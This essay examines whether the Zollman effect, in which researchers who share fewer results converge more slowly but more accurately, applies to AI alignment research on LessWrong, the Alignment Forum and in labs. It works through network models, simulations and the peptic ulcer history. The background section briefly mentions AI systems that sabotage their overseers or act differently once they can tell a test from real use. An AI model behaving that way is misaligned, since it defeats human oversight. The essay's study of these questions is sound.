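# Does the benefit of sparse communication apply to AI alignment research? Open forums, closed labs and the Zollman effect

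## Background: alignment researchers, their forums and the claim that less communication can help

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend and respect human values. Much of its public discussion takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and many newcomers start from the same few reading lists. Companies also do a large share of the work and keep much of it confidential.

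In some mathematical models of research communities, scientists who see fewer of one another's results take longer to agree but more often agree on the truth. Philosophers of science call this the Zollman effect, after Kevin Zollman, who described it in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* in 2007. If the effect holds for alignment research, the open forums may do harm that their users do not notice, and company secrecy may do some unintended good.

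### What alignment researchers work on

The company behind a system such as ChatGPT first trains a model to predict text, then adjusts it by rewarding the answers that human or automated judges prefer. The resulting system is usually polite and useful, but it is much harder to learn how it will act in situations nobody tested, once it can tell a test from real use, or when it knows more than its judges. Alignment researchers work on these problems. "AI safety" is a wider and looser label. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys, defines technical AI safety as work meant to stop future systems from having large, unintended harmful effects.

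The same survey sorts the field into dozens of research agendas, which differ in methods and assumptions as well as topic. Interpretability researchers try to take a neural network apart and work out what its components compute. Researchers in AI control assume that the system is hostile and design arrangements under which it can still do useful work without sabotage. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy, and its researchers try to define what an agent or a goal is. Some of these groups are rivals. Within interpretability, one camp hopes for a complete account of a network's inner workings, while another applies simple, quick tools to particular safety problems without aiming for completeness.

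Alignment research was already varied in 2022, when Kirchner and colleagues ran an automated analysis of the field's existing texts for *Researching Alignment Research* and found five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists them: work on systems that act, work on systems that only classify or generate, theoretical foundations, the extraction of human values, and governance. A long survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), describes the field as having a shared goal but no shared methodology. So a newcomer has to choose an approach that nobody can yet prove is right.

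### Where they work

The best-resourced places to do alignment research are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others). Their researchers can study the internals of models that outsiders cannot inspect, and they publish some of what they find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* relies only on public information, and its compilers acknowledge that this makes their picture inaccurate by an unknown factor.

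Outside the companies, alignment researchers work at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, but David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Other researchers work independently and often make their names by posting online.

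Alignment research is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical work in 67 active organisations, and that another 500 or so people work in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The figures come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and a good deal of intuition. Readers objected that the counts for the labs looked low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40 where the author had 30. The total depends more on who counts as an alignment researcher than on such corrections. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* guesses that more than 500 people in the labs' post-training teams, which refine a model after its first long round of training, work on making models behave well, and whether to include them all is a matter of judgment.

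### The forums and the reading lists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded the discussion site LessWrong in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Anyone can open an account and post. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Writers also accumulate karma, and users with more of it have heavier votes.

The AI Alignment Forum dates from 2018. The LessWrong team runs it on LessWrong's database but admits members selectively. According to the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 page, between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. According to the Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the Forum automatically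 appears on LessWrong, and Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum. Each site keeps its own karma score.

The Forum's founders wanted more communication among alignment researchers. They called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not settled on common methods or standards, and thought that letting them share ideas more easily was among the best ways to help the field. They argued that a forum could do this better than journals because publication is immediate and readers grade quality themselves. Zollman's result puts in doubt the view that more communication helps a field that has not yet worked out which approach is right, although the view is sensible and most scientists would share it.

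The Forum also recommends the same four "sequences", or ordered series of posts, to new researchers. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, wrote *Embedded Agency*, and ARC's Paul Christiano wrote *Iterated Amplification*. The other two are *Value Learning*, by DeepMind's Rohin Shah, and *AGI Safety from First Principles*, by Richard Ngo, who had left DeepMind. The page presents the four sequences as covering several schools of thought, so people who read them need not form the same opinions, but a shared list can still narrow what they look at. One reader, who arrived in late 2021, commented that they had taken the advice literally, started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top, found it confusing, and did not know of anything else important to read, though this is only a single case. The same reader wanted the page to link to AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory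 course in which small groups work through a set curriculum. That would have made the list longer, but newcomers would still have shared it.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* contends that web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain a single AI safety community across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. A lab employee, a doctoral student and an unpaid enthusiast may therefore read the same post at about the same time.

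### Networks, links and density

Judging whether such a community communicates too much requires a way to measure how much it communicates. The models use a communication network, in which each researcher is a point and a link joins two researchers who see each other's results.

If four researchers, Ada, Ben, Carla and Dan, sit at the corners of a square and share results only along its sides, they form a ring. Ada sees the results of her neighbours, Ben and Dan, but not those of Carla, who sits diagonally opposite. Carla's findings can affect Ada only by changing what Ben or Dan does next. If the four also share results along the diagonals, each sees everyone's results, and the network is complete.

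Density is the share of possible links that exist. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which makes six for four people. The complete network has all six, a density of 100%. The ring has four of the six, or 67%. Removing one link from the ring leaves the four people in a line, with three links and a density of 50%. Removing another splits the group into two parts that never hear from each other. Networks with the same density can have different shapes. If Ada has a link to each of the others and they have none among themselves, there are again three links, but every result of Ada's reaches the whole group at once.

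In a large group, personal acquaintance produces only a very sparse network. Six hundred researchers have 179,700 possible links, and a ring would use only a third of one percent of them. A website can connect researchers who have never met. If all 600 read the same posts, and the posts contain the results, the network is complete. It is not complete if the posts contain only opinions, or if most people read only the most popular few. Counting readers is not enough to tell these cases apart.

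### Why a field may want its members to disagree

The case for limiting communication among researchers starts from the idea that a field can suffer when all its members make the same reasonable choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher used the example of chemists in the 1780s, who had to choose between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and then an experiment reverses the two numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news spreads. Each chemist has acted rationally, but nobody in charge of chemistry would put everyone on a theory with so slight a lead. Kitcher wanted some members of the community to work on the less promising idea. He thought geology was better off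 because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists' calculations seemed to rule it out.

Kitcher also worked out when dividing scientists between two methods gives a better chance of success than putting them all on one. In his model, *N* scientists look for the structure of a molecule. If *n* of them use the first method, its chance of success is *p*₁(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p*₁ is the method's maximum chance of success and *k* measures how quickly adding scientists helps. The second method has the same form with *p*₂, and the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number to put on the first method is then (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*k*), and dividing the group is better than putting everyone on one method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*. For example, with 20 scientists, *k* = 0.1, and maximum chances of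 60% and 30%, the chance of success is about 52% if everyone uses the better method and about 59% if 13 use the better and 7 the worse. Dividing the group helps here because the twentieth person on the better method adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on the worse one adds nearly three.

A LessWrong post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that real scientists facing odds of 0.51 to 0.49 would suspend judgement and explore both theories. This seems right for near-ties. The objection is weaker in du Toit's case, where most geologists considered the matter settled, and the post acknowledges that larger gaps are harder to deal with. The objection also applies to Zollman's model, whose simulated scientists always work on whatever they currently think best.

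The disagreement has to end at some point, because a field that never settles cannot use what it learns. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) discusses what philosophers call transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them properly and then gives way to agreement. Stubborn individuals can produce it, as can funders who pay for unpopular work. Kitcher thought ambition might help, since a scientist who wants credit has reason to work where few others do. Sparse communication can also produce transient diversity, though it is an odd mechanism because it works by keeping evidence from people.

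### The argument under test

Applied to alignment, the case for sparse communication needs six claims.

1. For some problems, a group whose members see less of one another's work is more likely to reach the truth. In Zollman's simulations, an unlucky run of results in a sparse network misleads a few neighbours, while in a complete network it can turn everyone away from the better option.
2. This happens only in a hard regime, where the rival options are nearly equal, each round of research brings little data and the researchers are few. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit is not robust when the model's parameters change.
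3. The open questions of alignment lie in that regime.
4. The forum community is dense in the relevant sense and agrees too early. The name for such agreement is premature convergence: people settle before the evidence supports it and then stop testing the alternatives.
5. Lab confidentiality supplies useful sparsity, by letting groups of researchers develop their ideas out of each other's sight.
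6. The gain in accuracy is worth the delay.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Alignment might be as hard as the models require while forum users still disagree widely, in which case there is no early agreement for sparse communication to prevent. Dense communication may not produce agreement, since people who read the same posts may draw opposite conclusions. Even if the forums do cause early agreement, the labs might not correct it. A lab can be a silo, a group whose members share freely with each other but little with outsiders, and such a group is itself a complete network. Its staff can also read the forums, while forum users cannot read the lab's internal documents, so only the links from lab to forum are missing.

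The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. If sparse communication never helps, the argument fails. If it helps far beyond the hard regime, the argument is easier to make, because it no longer matters how hard alignment questions are. The claim about confidentiality is needed only to show that existing secrecy does some good. Someone who rejects it can still favour engineered independence, meaning rules that deliberately keep researchers from influencing each other for a time. A slower, more accurate community is worth having only if its answers arrive before people have to act on them, so its value depends on how fast AI develops and how much accuracy the delay adds.

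## How limiting communication can make a group more accurate

The claim that a group can do better when its members see less of one another's work comes from a model simple enough to check by hand. The economists Bala and Goyal (1996) built it in *Learning from Neighbors* to study how people choose between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one, as when farmers consider a new crop. Zollman applied the model to scientists choosing a research method.

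### The model

A group of researchers has an old method and a new one. Everyone knows that the old method succeeds, say, half the time. The new method's success rate is either π, slightly above one half, or 1 − π, slightly below it, and nobody knows which. Each researcher has a belief, the probability they assign to the new method being better.

In each round, every researcher uses the method they currently think is better, which is the new one if their belief is above 0.5 and the old one if it is below. They then use Bayes' rule to update their belief based on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.

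Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A belief of 0.66 corresponds to odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94 to 1. Each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by π/(1 − π), and each failure divides them by the same amount. After *s* successes and *f* failures, then,

new odds = old odds × (π/(1 − π))^(*s* − *f*).

If π is 0.6, each success with the new method multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by two thirds. Results from the old method don't change these odds, because the old method succeeds equally often whether the new one is better or worse.

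Statisticians call this kind of choice a two-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces two slot machines with different payout rates. *Scientific Polarization* (2017), a study of how scientists come to disagree, follows the 2007 version closely because a single number represents each scientist's whole opinion.

Bala and Goyal made two simplifying assumptions about how people think, and Zollman kept both. Researchers in the model care only about the next result, so they never try a method they doubt just to learn more about it. They also draw no conclusions from their neighbours' choices. A real scientist who saw a colleague drop the new method after a run of good results might guess that the colleague had heard of bad results from someone else. The model leaves out this kind of reasoning because it would have made the mathematics much harder. If researchers did reason this way, their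 choices would reveal something about results their neighbours couldn't see directly, and a sparse network would hide less than its links suggest.

### Four researchers and two unlucky results

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, study one disease. They put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D think the new treatment is better, so only they test it. It is better, but C and D each get an unlucky result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result is equivalent to one failure in the model with π at 0.6.

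If all four share their results, everyone multiplies their odds by 2/3 twice, or by 4/9 in total. D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, and her belief falls to 0.463. The others were less confident to begin with, so they end up below her. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the group never discovers that the new treatment is in fact better. The probability of two such results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

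If the four sit on a ring in the order A, C, B, D, then C and D are opposite each other and neither sees the other's result.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After round one, everyone shares | After round one, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.564 |

A and B each have both testers as neighbours, so they are as discouraged as before. C sees only her own failure, which is enough to make her stop. D also sees only her own failure, but her credence is still above 0.5. (Bayes' rule gives 0.564, although Zollman prints 0.5621, apparently a slip.) So she runs another test, which gives the group another chance to find out that it was unlucky.

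D may still fail, since one more bad result would take her below 0.5 and end the testing. But if each later result has a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment, the standard formula for a random walk gives her at least a one in three chance of never falling below 0.5. In that case, good results accumulate. When they outnumber bad ones by three, counting from this point, B starts testing too, and A joins when the lead reaches four. C doesn't see D's results, but a single good result from B is enough for her to start testing again.

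The result depends on C and D, the testers, sitting opposite each other. If they were next to each other on the ring, each would see both failures, and all four would stop, just as they do with full sharing. Four people can sit around a ring in three different orders, and the testers are next to each other in two of them.

The example also shows why sharing can be good for each researcher and bad for the group. Suppose that every later result has the same 60% chance of being favourable. With full sharing, the four abandon the new treatment if their common record ever has two more failures than successes, which has a (2/3)², or about 44%, chance of happening. If C and D worked alone, D would have the same 44% chance of giving up, but C's chance would be 67%, so C is better off with D's data. However, the chance that both give up is only 0.44 × 0.67, or about 30%, because their results are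 independent. Separate records therefore make it more likely that someone is still testing, and the others can learn from that person's results if a link connects them.

### Why the group cannot correct itself

This result depends on two features of the model: people test only the treatment they favour, and testing the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one. Zollman points out that if researchers received evidence about both treatments whatever they believed, they would keep learning about the new treatment even after giving up on it. The same would be true if experiments on the old treatment also gave evidence about the new one. In either case, an unlucky start would delay the group but would not decide the outcome.

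The group can make a lasting mistake only if the new method is better, by abandoning it before testing it enough. If the new method is worse, the people who test it will keep seeing poor results until they stop, so the group always settles on the right answer and communication affects only how long that takes.

Researchers in Zollman's model work on different things because they have seen different evidence, so the model does not need the ambition that Kitcher thought might keep scientists on different theories.

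### Groups with a "royal family"

Bala and Goyal showed that extra links can harm learning even in an infinite population. In their model, people are arranged on an endless line, and each sees only the neighbours on either side. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of the new option, which is in fact better, and the population is certain to learn this. That certainty is lost when a "royal family" of five people whom everyone can see is added.

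Suppose all five royals fail in the first round. Everyone else sees those five failures and at most three successes (their own and their two neighbours'), so failures outnumber successes by at least two. If π is 0.6 and nobody's starting belief is above 0.69, that difference lowers everyone's belief below 0.5. The entire population switches to the old option and stays there, even though infinitely many people tried the new one in the first round and most of them succeeded. With π at 0.6, the probability that all five royals fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Without the royal family, the probability of ending up wrong is zero.

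Bala and Goyal explain the plain line's success by what they call local independence. Two people are locally independent if their neighbourhoods do not overlap, so that no single result can influence both. If *k* such people are confident enough at the start, and each has at least a probability λ of never having enough bad luck to give up on the better option, then the population ends up with the wrong option with probability at most (1 − λ)^*k*. With ten such people and λ at one third, that is under 2%. One person who keeps using the better option is enough because, as Bala and Goyal also proved, everyone in a connected population does equally well in the long run, so the rest eventually adopt it too.

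A royal family removes this protection because it is in everybody's neighbourhood. The example doesn't show whether the trouble comes from the number of links or from a few people having far more influence than the rest. It also depends on an infinite population, and in a finite one there is always some chance that everybody is unlucky at once.

### What the simulations found

Zollman ran simulations of small groups. Each researcher began with a random belief between 0 and 1, and the new method was always better. A run failed if everyone was using the old method and succeeded if everyone's belief in the new one had passed 0.9999. He compared three networks: the ring, the complete network, and a "wheel", which is a ring with one member also linked to everyone else. For each network and group size, he recorded how many of 10,000 runs succeeded.

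The ring did best at every group size, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, though the complete network succeeded much faster than the others. Zollman warns against taking the exact success rates seriously, because they depend on how much better the new method is. Some groups also fail whatever the network. With random starting beliefs, one in eight groups of three begins with nobody in favour of the new method, so they never test it. Zollman believed that the three networks would rank in the same order for any setting, but Rosenstock and colleagues later disputed this.

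Three networks are a small sample, so he also tested every possible network of three to six people, with 10,000 runs each. Among the networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. The only other measure that significantly improved the prediction was the clustering coefficient, which captures how often a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Networks with less clustering did better. Unequal influence, measured by how unevenly the links were spread, had no correlation with success. At least for small groups, this answers the question that the royal family example left open. The wheel does worse than the ring because it has more links, and spreading the same number of links more evenly would not help.

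Four of the five most reliable networks were minimally connected, meaning that removing any one link would split the group in two. A minimally connected network of six people has five of the fifteen possible links. The five fastest networks had all fifteen links or were missing at most three.

To see what protected the sparse groups, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most reliable six-person network. About four times as many people changed method after disappointing results in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round in the complete network. The last tester there has already taken in everyone else's bad news and has little confidence left, which is also why D's figure was 0.463 in one case and 0.564 in the other.

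Accurate results also spread slowly in a sparse network, so greater accuracy takes more time. Among the networks of six, success rates all lay between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. A small gain in reliability sometimes took much longer to achieve. Complete networks succeeded faster as they grew, while rings and wheels became slower.

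A group can also have too few links. If it splits into separate parts, a part in which nobody favours the new method cannot learn from the others that it works. This appears to have happened in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which simulated each network 10,000 times. The randomly generated networks did worse than the others, probably because many had broken into pieces, some so small that nobody inside was inclined to experiment. The whole group agreed on the wrong answer only in the complete network and only on the harder problems. This supports Zollman's result, but there were only isolated cases.

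### When both methods are uncertain

In the 2007 model, everyone knows exactly how well the old method works, which is rarely true of a research programme. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) drops this assumption. Researchers in this version estimate the success rate of both methods and use the one with the higher estimate. For each method, a researcher starts with α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, both random numbers between 0 and 4, then adds real successes to α and real failures to β. The estimated success rate is α/(α + β).

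One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, and each researcher makes 1,000 attempts per round. Luck typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the difference between the methods, so even an experiment this large can easily favour the wrong one. Zollman checked after 10,000 rounds whether everyone had settled on the better method. This again happened more often in the ring than in the wheel, and more often in the wheel than in the complete network. Among all networks of up to six people, the denser ones did worse on average.

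In this version, researchers can return to a method they have abandoned. If the favoured method does worse than expected for long enough, their estimate of its success rate can drop below their estimate for the abandoned one, and they switch back. But they may never have a reason to. Suppose a researcher expects one method to succeed 25% of the time and another 75%, when the true figures are 80% and 75%. Because the second method works as well as she expected, she keeps using it and never discovers that the first is better.

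These results led Zollman to argue for transient diversity. In the complete network, the variety of methods in use vanished very quickly. In the ring and the wheel, it lasted much longer before the researchers agreed. Very firm initial opinions also preserve diversity, but researchers who had both firm opinions and few links often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, so their diversity was not transient.

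### The case of peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, excess stomach acid and bacteria were competing explanations. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of more than 1,000 people that found no bacteria living in the stomach. His method could not reliably detect the relevant bacteria, but doctors believed the result and, on the usual account, gave up the bacterial explanation for decades. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause.

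In Zollman's view, nobody had behaved unreasonably. Palmer's study was careful and convincing, and too many people read it. Another part of the story resembles a disconnected network, where a researcher's persistence doesn't help the group because nobody sees the evidence. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not get his results published.

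Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether doctors had been pursuing the bacterial explanation before Palmer. They collected English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and searched 162 of them for terms related to bacteria and to acid. Of these, 145 mentioned acid, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those four merely included bacteria in a list. Researchers had largely dropped the idea before Palmer published anything.

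Radomski and colleagues point to other reasons for the bacterial hypothesis's decline. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and many doctors blamed stress, especially after a wave of cases among soldiers in the Second World War. Many researchers also thought that several causes worked together, so they were not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

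Their search may have missed some work on bacteria because it covered only journal papers in English, and software had labelled many of them by topic. The results are still strong evidence against the usual story about Palmer. They are weaker evidence about why the bacterial explanation lost support earlier, when a misleading result that spread widely could have played some part.

The ulcer case also fits the model badly in another way. Zollman's simulated researchers get misleading results through bad luck, which repeating the experiment tends to correct, but Palmer's method would have misled anyone who repeated it. The field needed somebody to notice the flaw, and Radomski and colleagues argue that this is more likely when more people read a study. A 1940 paper that Palmer cited had already warned about the technique.

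Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a better example. Scientists would have to have pursued the better theory first and then abandoned it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely rather than because of dogmatism or bias. Scientists who disagree about a theory usually split into camps, which keeps both options alive. Radomski and colleagues count continental drift among the few theories that a field wrongly rejected or ignored, but they do not think the spread of misleading results was the main reason. They still consider the models useful, because a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest where to look for it before anyone has observed it.

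## The conditions under which the benefit disappears

Zollman expected the ring to beat the complete network whatever parameter values his model used. His simulations used groups of at most ten and a new method that succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model over a much wider range of values and, in most of that range, could not detect any advantage for the ring.

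### Near-equal rivals, little data, few researchers

Rosenstock and colleagues kept the model's rules and varied the new method's success rate (from 0.501 to 0.7), the number of trials each researcher makes per round, and the group size (from 4 to 100). They ran at least 10,000 simulations of each combination and counted how many groups settled on the better method.

With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's lead over the fully connected group was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. A drug that cures 525 patients in a thousand instead of 500 is a modest improvement, but it is enough for a fully connected group of ten to get the right answer practically every time, and sooner than the ring does.

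Smaller batches of data widened the ring network's lead. Researchers need roughly the same total amount of data to reach a conclusion, so those who work in small batches reconsider more often. Each time, they may stop testing because of a short run of bad luck.

The ring network's lead in success rate over the complete network narrowed in larger groups. With Zollman's parameter values and 100 researchers, the ring succeeded in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%, though the ring was far slower.

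These three results give the three conditions for the hard regime. Across all their settings, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's lead was larger where groups took longer to reach agreement. They never saw the complete network do better than the ring, so in the basic model sparse links slow a group down but don't make it less accurate. They also acknowledge that the ring may still have a lead too small for their simulations to detect.

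### A measure of difficulty

The first two conditions can be combined into a single number. Neither Zollman nor Rosenstock and colleagues calculate it, and the percentages below are arithmetic from the assumptions of the 2007 model.

Suppose the new method succeeds with probability 0.5 + *e* and a researcher tries it *n* times. Beliefs in the model depend on successes minus failures, so a batch misleads when failures outnumber successes. On average the researcher gets *en* more successes than *n*/2, while luck typically moves the count by about √*n*/2, which is one standard deviation. The method's real advantage is thus worth 2*e*√*n* standard deviations, and the chance that bad luck hides it is about

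Φ(−2*e*√*n*),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A value near 50% means that a batch is hardly better than a coin toss.

The table applies this to a group of ten. About half of them initially favour the new method, so in a complete network everyone sees roughly five batches in the first round.

| Success rate of new method | Trials per batch | One batch misleads | Five pooled batches mislead | Ring's lead with ten researchers |
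|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 1,000 | 47% | 44% | Larger than at 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 1,000 | 26% | 8% | Under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 1,000 | 6% | 0.02% | None |
| 0.51 | 10 | 47% | 44% | Larger than with 1,000 trials |

The first and last rows are equally difficult because a tenfold larger advantage makes up for a hundredfold smaller batch. A field that can't find approaches that differ more can still leave the hard regime by running bigger experiments, but it needs four times as much data if the advantage is halved.

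The formula gives only the direction of the evidence, but the strength of the evidence matters too. When the new method succeeds 52.5% of the time, an average batch of 1,000 trials moves an undecided researcher from a belief of 0.5 to above 0.99. At 50.1%, a typical batch moves the same researcher only to about 0.53 or 0.47, depending on luck. In the second case, researchers spend many rounds near the belief at which they switch methods, and chance could push them across it in any of those rounds.

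### Why large groups are safer, and when they are not

Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to the amount of information a large group collects, but this can only be part of the explanation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's values, the first round's pooled results favor the worse option about a third of the time, yet the complete network fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

Starting beliefs account for most of the rest. In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so the person who started out most confident in the new method is the last to give it up, and the group fails only if that person does. If the new method really is better, the mathematics of random walks limits this risk. Someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in the method's favour has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever falling to even odds.

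The simulated researchers start with random beliefs between 0 and 1. In a group of 100, the most confident one usually starts at about 0.99, and the limit on the group's risk of failure averages about 1%. The simulations gave 0.88%. For a group of six the limit averages 19%, which fits the success rates of 80% to 90% that Zollman found in networks of that size.

This limit on the failure rate is the same for easy and hard questions. On easy questions the failure rate is far below the limit, because a whole round of data nearly always favors the right answer before anybody reconsiders, while on hard questions it comes close. A sparse network can only prevent failures that would occur in a complete network, so with 100 such researchers it can raise the success rate by about one percentage point at most.

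But this protection depends on somebody being very confident, which random starting beliefs guarantee in a large group. If 100 researchers all began with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6, then with Zollman's values and full sharing they would have nearly a one in five chance of abandoning the better method after a single round. A large field whose members start with similar, lukewarm opinions may therefore be much more likely to make this mistake than the simulations of large groups suggest. For the same reason, "few researchers" is best read as few people with firm and differing views who are willing to act on them.

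### Researchers who explore

So far every simulated researcher has worked only on the method they think best. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, relaxed this assumption. Eight researchers chose between a safe option whose payoff was always 0 and a risky one whose payoff averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 9. Each researcher compared the options' average payoffs so far, using their own and their neighbours' results. They chose the option with the higher average with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

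When ε was low, the ring earned more than the complete network. When it was high, the complete network earned more.

The benefit disappears because exploration keeps the group testing the option it doubts, as missing links did in Zollman's model. If all eight agents wrongly prefer the safe option and ε is 0.05, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them tries the risky option in any round. If ε is 0.35, the chance is 97%. More links then help the resulting evidence reach everybody.

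The measure of success also favors the complete network here. Kummerfeld and Zollman averaged payoffs over all rounds, which rewards speed, whereas Zollman's 2007 simulations measured only whether the group ended up right. The reversal still limits the case for sparse communication, because the same network can help or hurt depending on a habit of its members.

In this model too, the effect of the network is smaller when the problem is easier. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.35, with researchers making 50 attempts per round, and raised the risky option's average payoff from 1 to 4. This shrank both the ring's advantage among cautious researchers and the complete network's advantage among exploratory ones. By the same kind of arithmetic as before, a batch is misleading 22% of the time when the average payoff is 1, and less than 0.1% of the time when it is 4.

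Even if exploration works well, scientists left to themselves may do too little of it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries the doubtful option takes the risk and everyone shares what they learn. A strategy that is sensible for one researcher may also not be good for the group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of the Crowds vs. Groupthink*, compared many common learning strategies and found that how well a strategy works alone has essentially nothing to do with how well it works in a network.

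### Researchers who copy

In other models, researchers search among many possible solutions instead of choosing between two methods. The solutions form a landscape in which height represents quality. A researcher moves uphill by improving a solution step by step, and can get stuck on a low peak from which any single step leads down.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 people on such landscapes for 200 steps. At each step, each person looked at a few others' solutions and considered either the best or the most common one, depending on the rule being tested. They adopted it only if it was better than their own. Otherwise, they changed one digit of their own solution and kept the change if it helped.

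Networks that spread information slowly did better than networks that spread it quickly when people copied the best solution, but worse when people considered the most common solution.

When people copy the best solution they can see, the whole group quickly settles on one peak, which may be a low one. Slow communication delays this. People who consider only the most common solution often find it no better than their own, so they search more for themselves, and fast communication then helps to spread the rare good finds. The highest scores came from people who considered the most common solution among just three others, whichever network they were in. On landscapes with a single peak, everyone eventually found the top, and the strategies differed only in speed.

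These results agree with Zollman's that a group which settles too quickly benefits from something that slows it down, but here the group settles for a different reason. People in this model stop searching because they cannot see anything better nearby. They always know exactly how good a solution is, so they never abandon a good idea because of bad luck.

### Researchers who keep both theories

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, gave simulated chemists two full theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen. Each chemist has a probability for each theory and separate predictions under each. They can share their probabilities, their predictions, or both.

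In one simulation, the evidence seemed to support phlogiston for 80 rounds and then oxygen. After the change, only four of the 24 chemists saw the evidence clearly, and the other 20 got very weak signals. Those 20 changed their minds faster on the complete network, and on a wheel with one of the four at its hub, than when the four formed a tight cluster with only seven links to the rest. On the ring, they were still changing their minds when the simulation stopped after 600 rounds.

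Here more links help and fewer links only cause delay, but this is not evidence against the Zollman effect. Hallgren and colleagues point out that their chemists do not choose their experiments. Evidence keeps arriving whatever the chemists believe, so an unlucky start cannot end the testing. Hallgren and colleagues suggest letting the chemists choose as the natural next step.

In a second simulation, whether two connected groups came to agree depended on what they shared. Eight chemists measured how much gas a burning substance took up, and another eight measured its change in mass. Each chemist gave 5% weight to the other group. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, the groups kept disagreeing despite constant communication, with the gas group favouring phlogiston and the mass group favouring oxygen. When they also shared how much they favoured each theory, both groups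 came to favour oxygen.

### Experiments with people

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, put people in small laboratory networks and had them guess numbers for a score that their neighbours could also see. In one experiment, members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when another answer was just as good. In two others, networks with tight local clusters did better on problems that required broad exploration, while networks with more long-distance links did better on problems that required less. This matches the models' central prediction that sparse or clustered communication helps mainly with hard problems.

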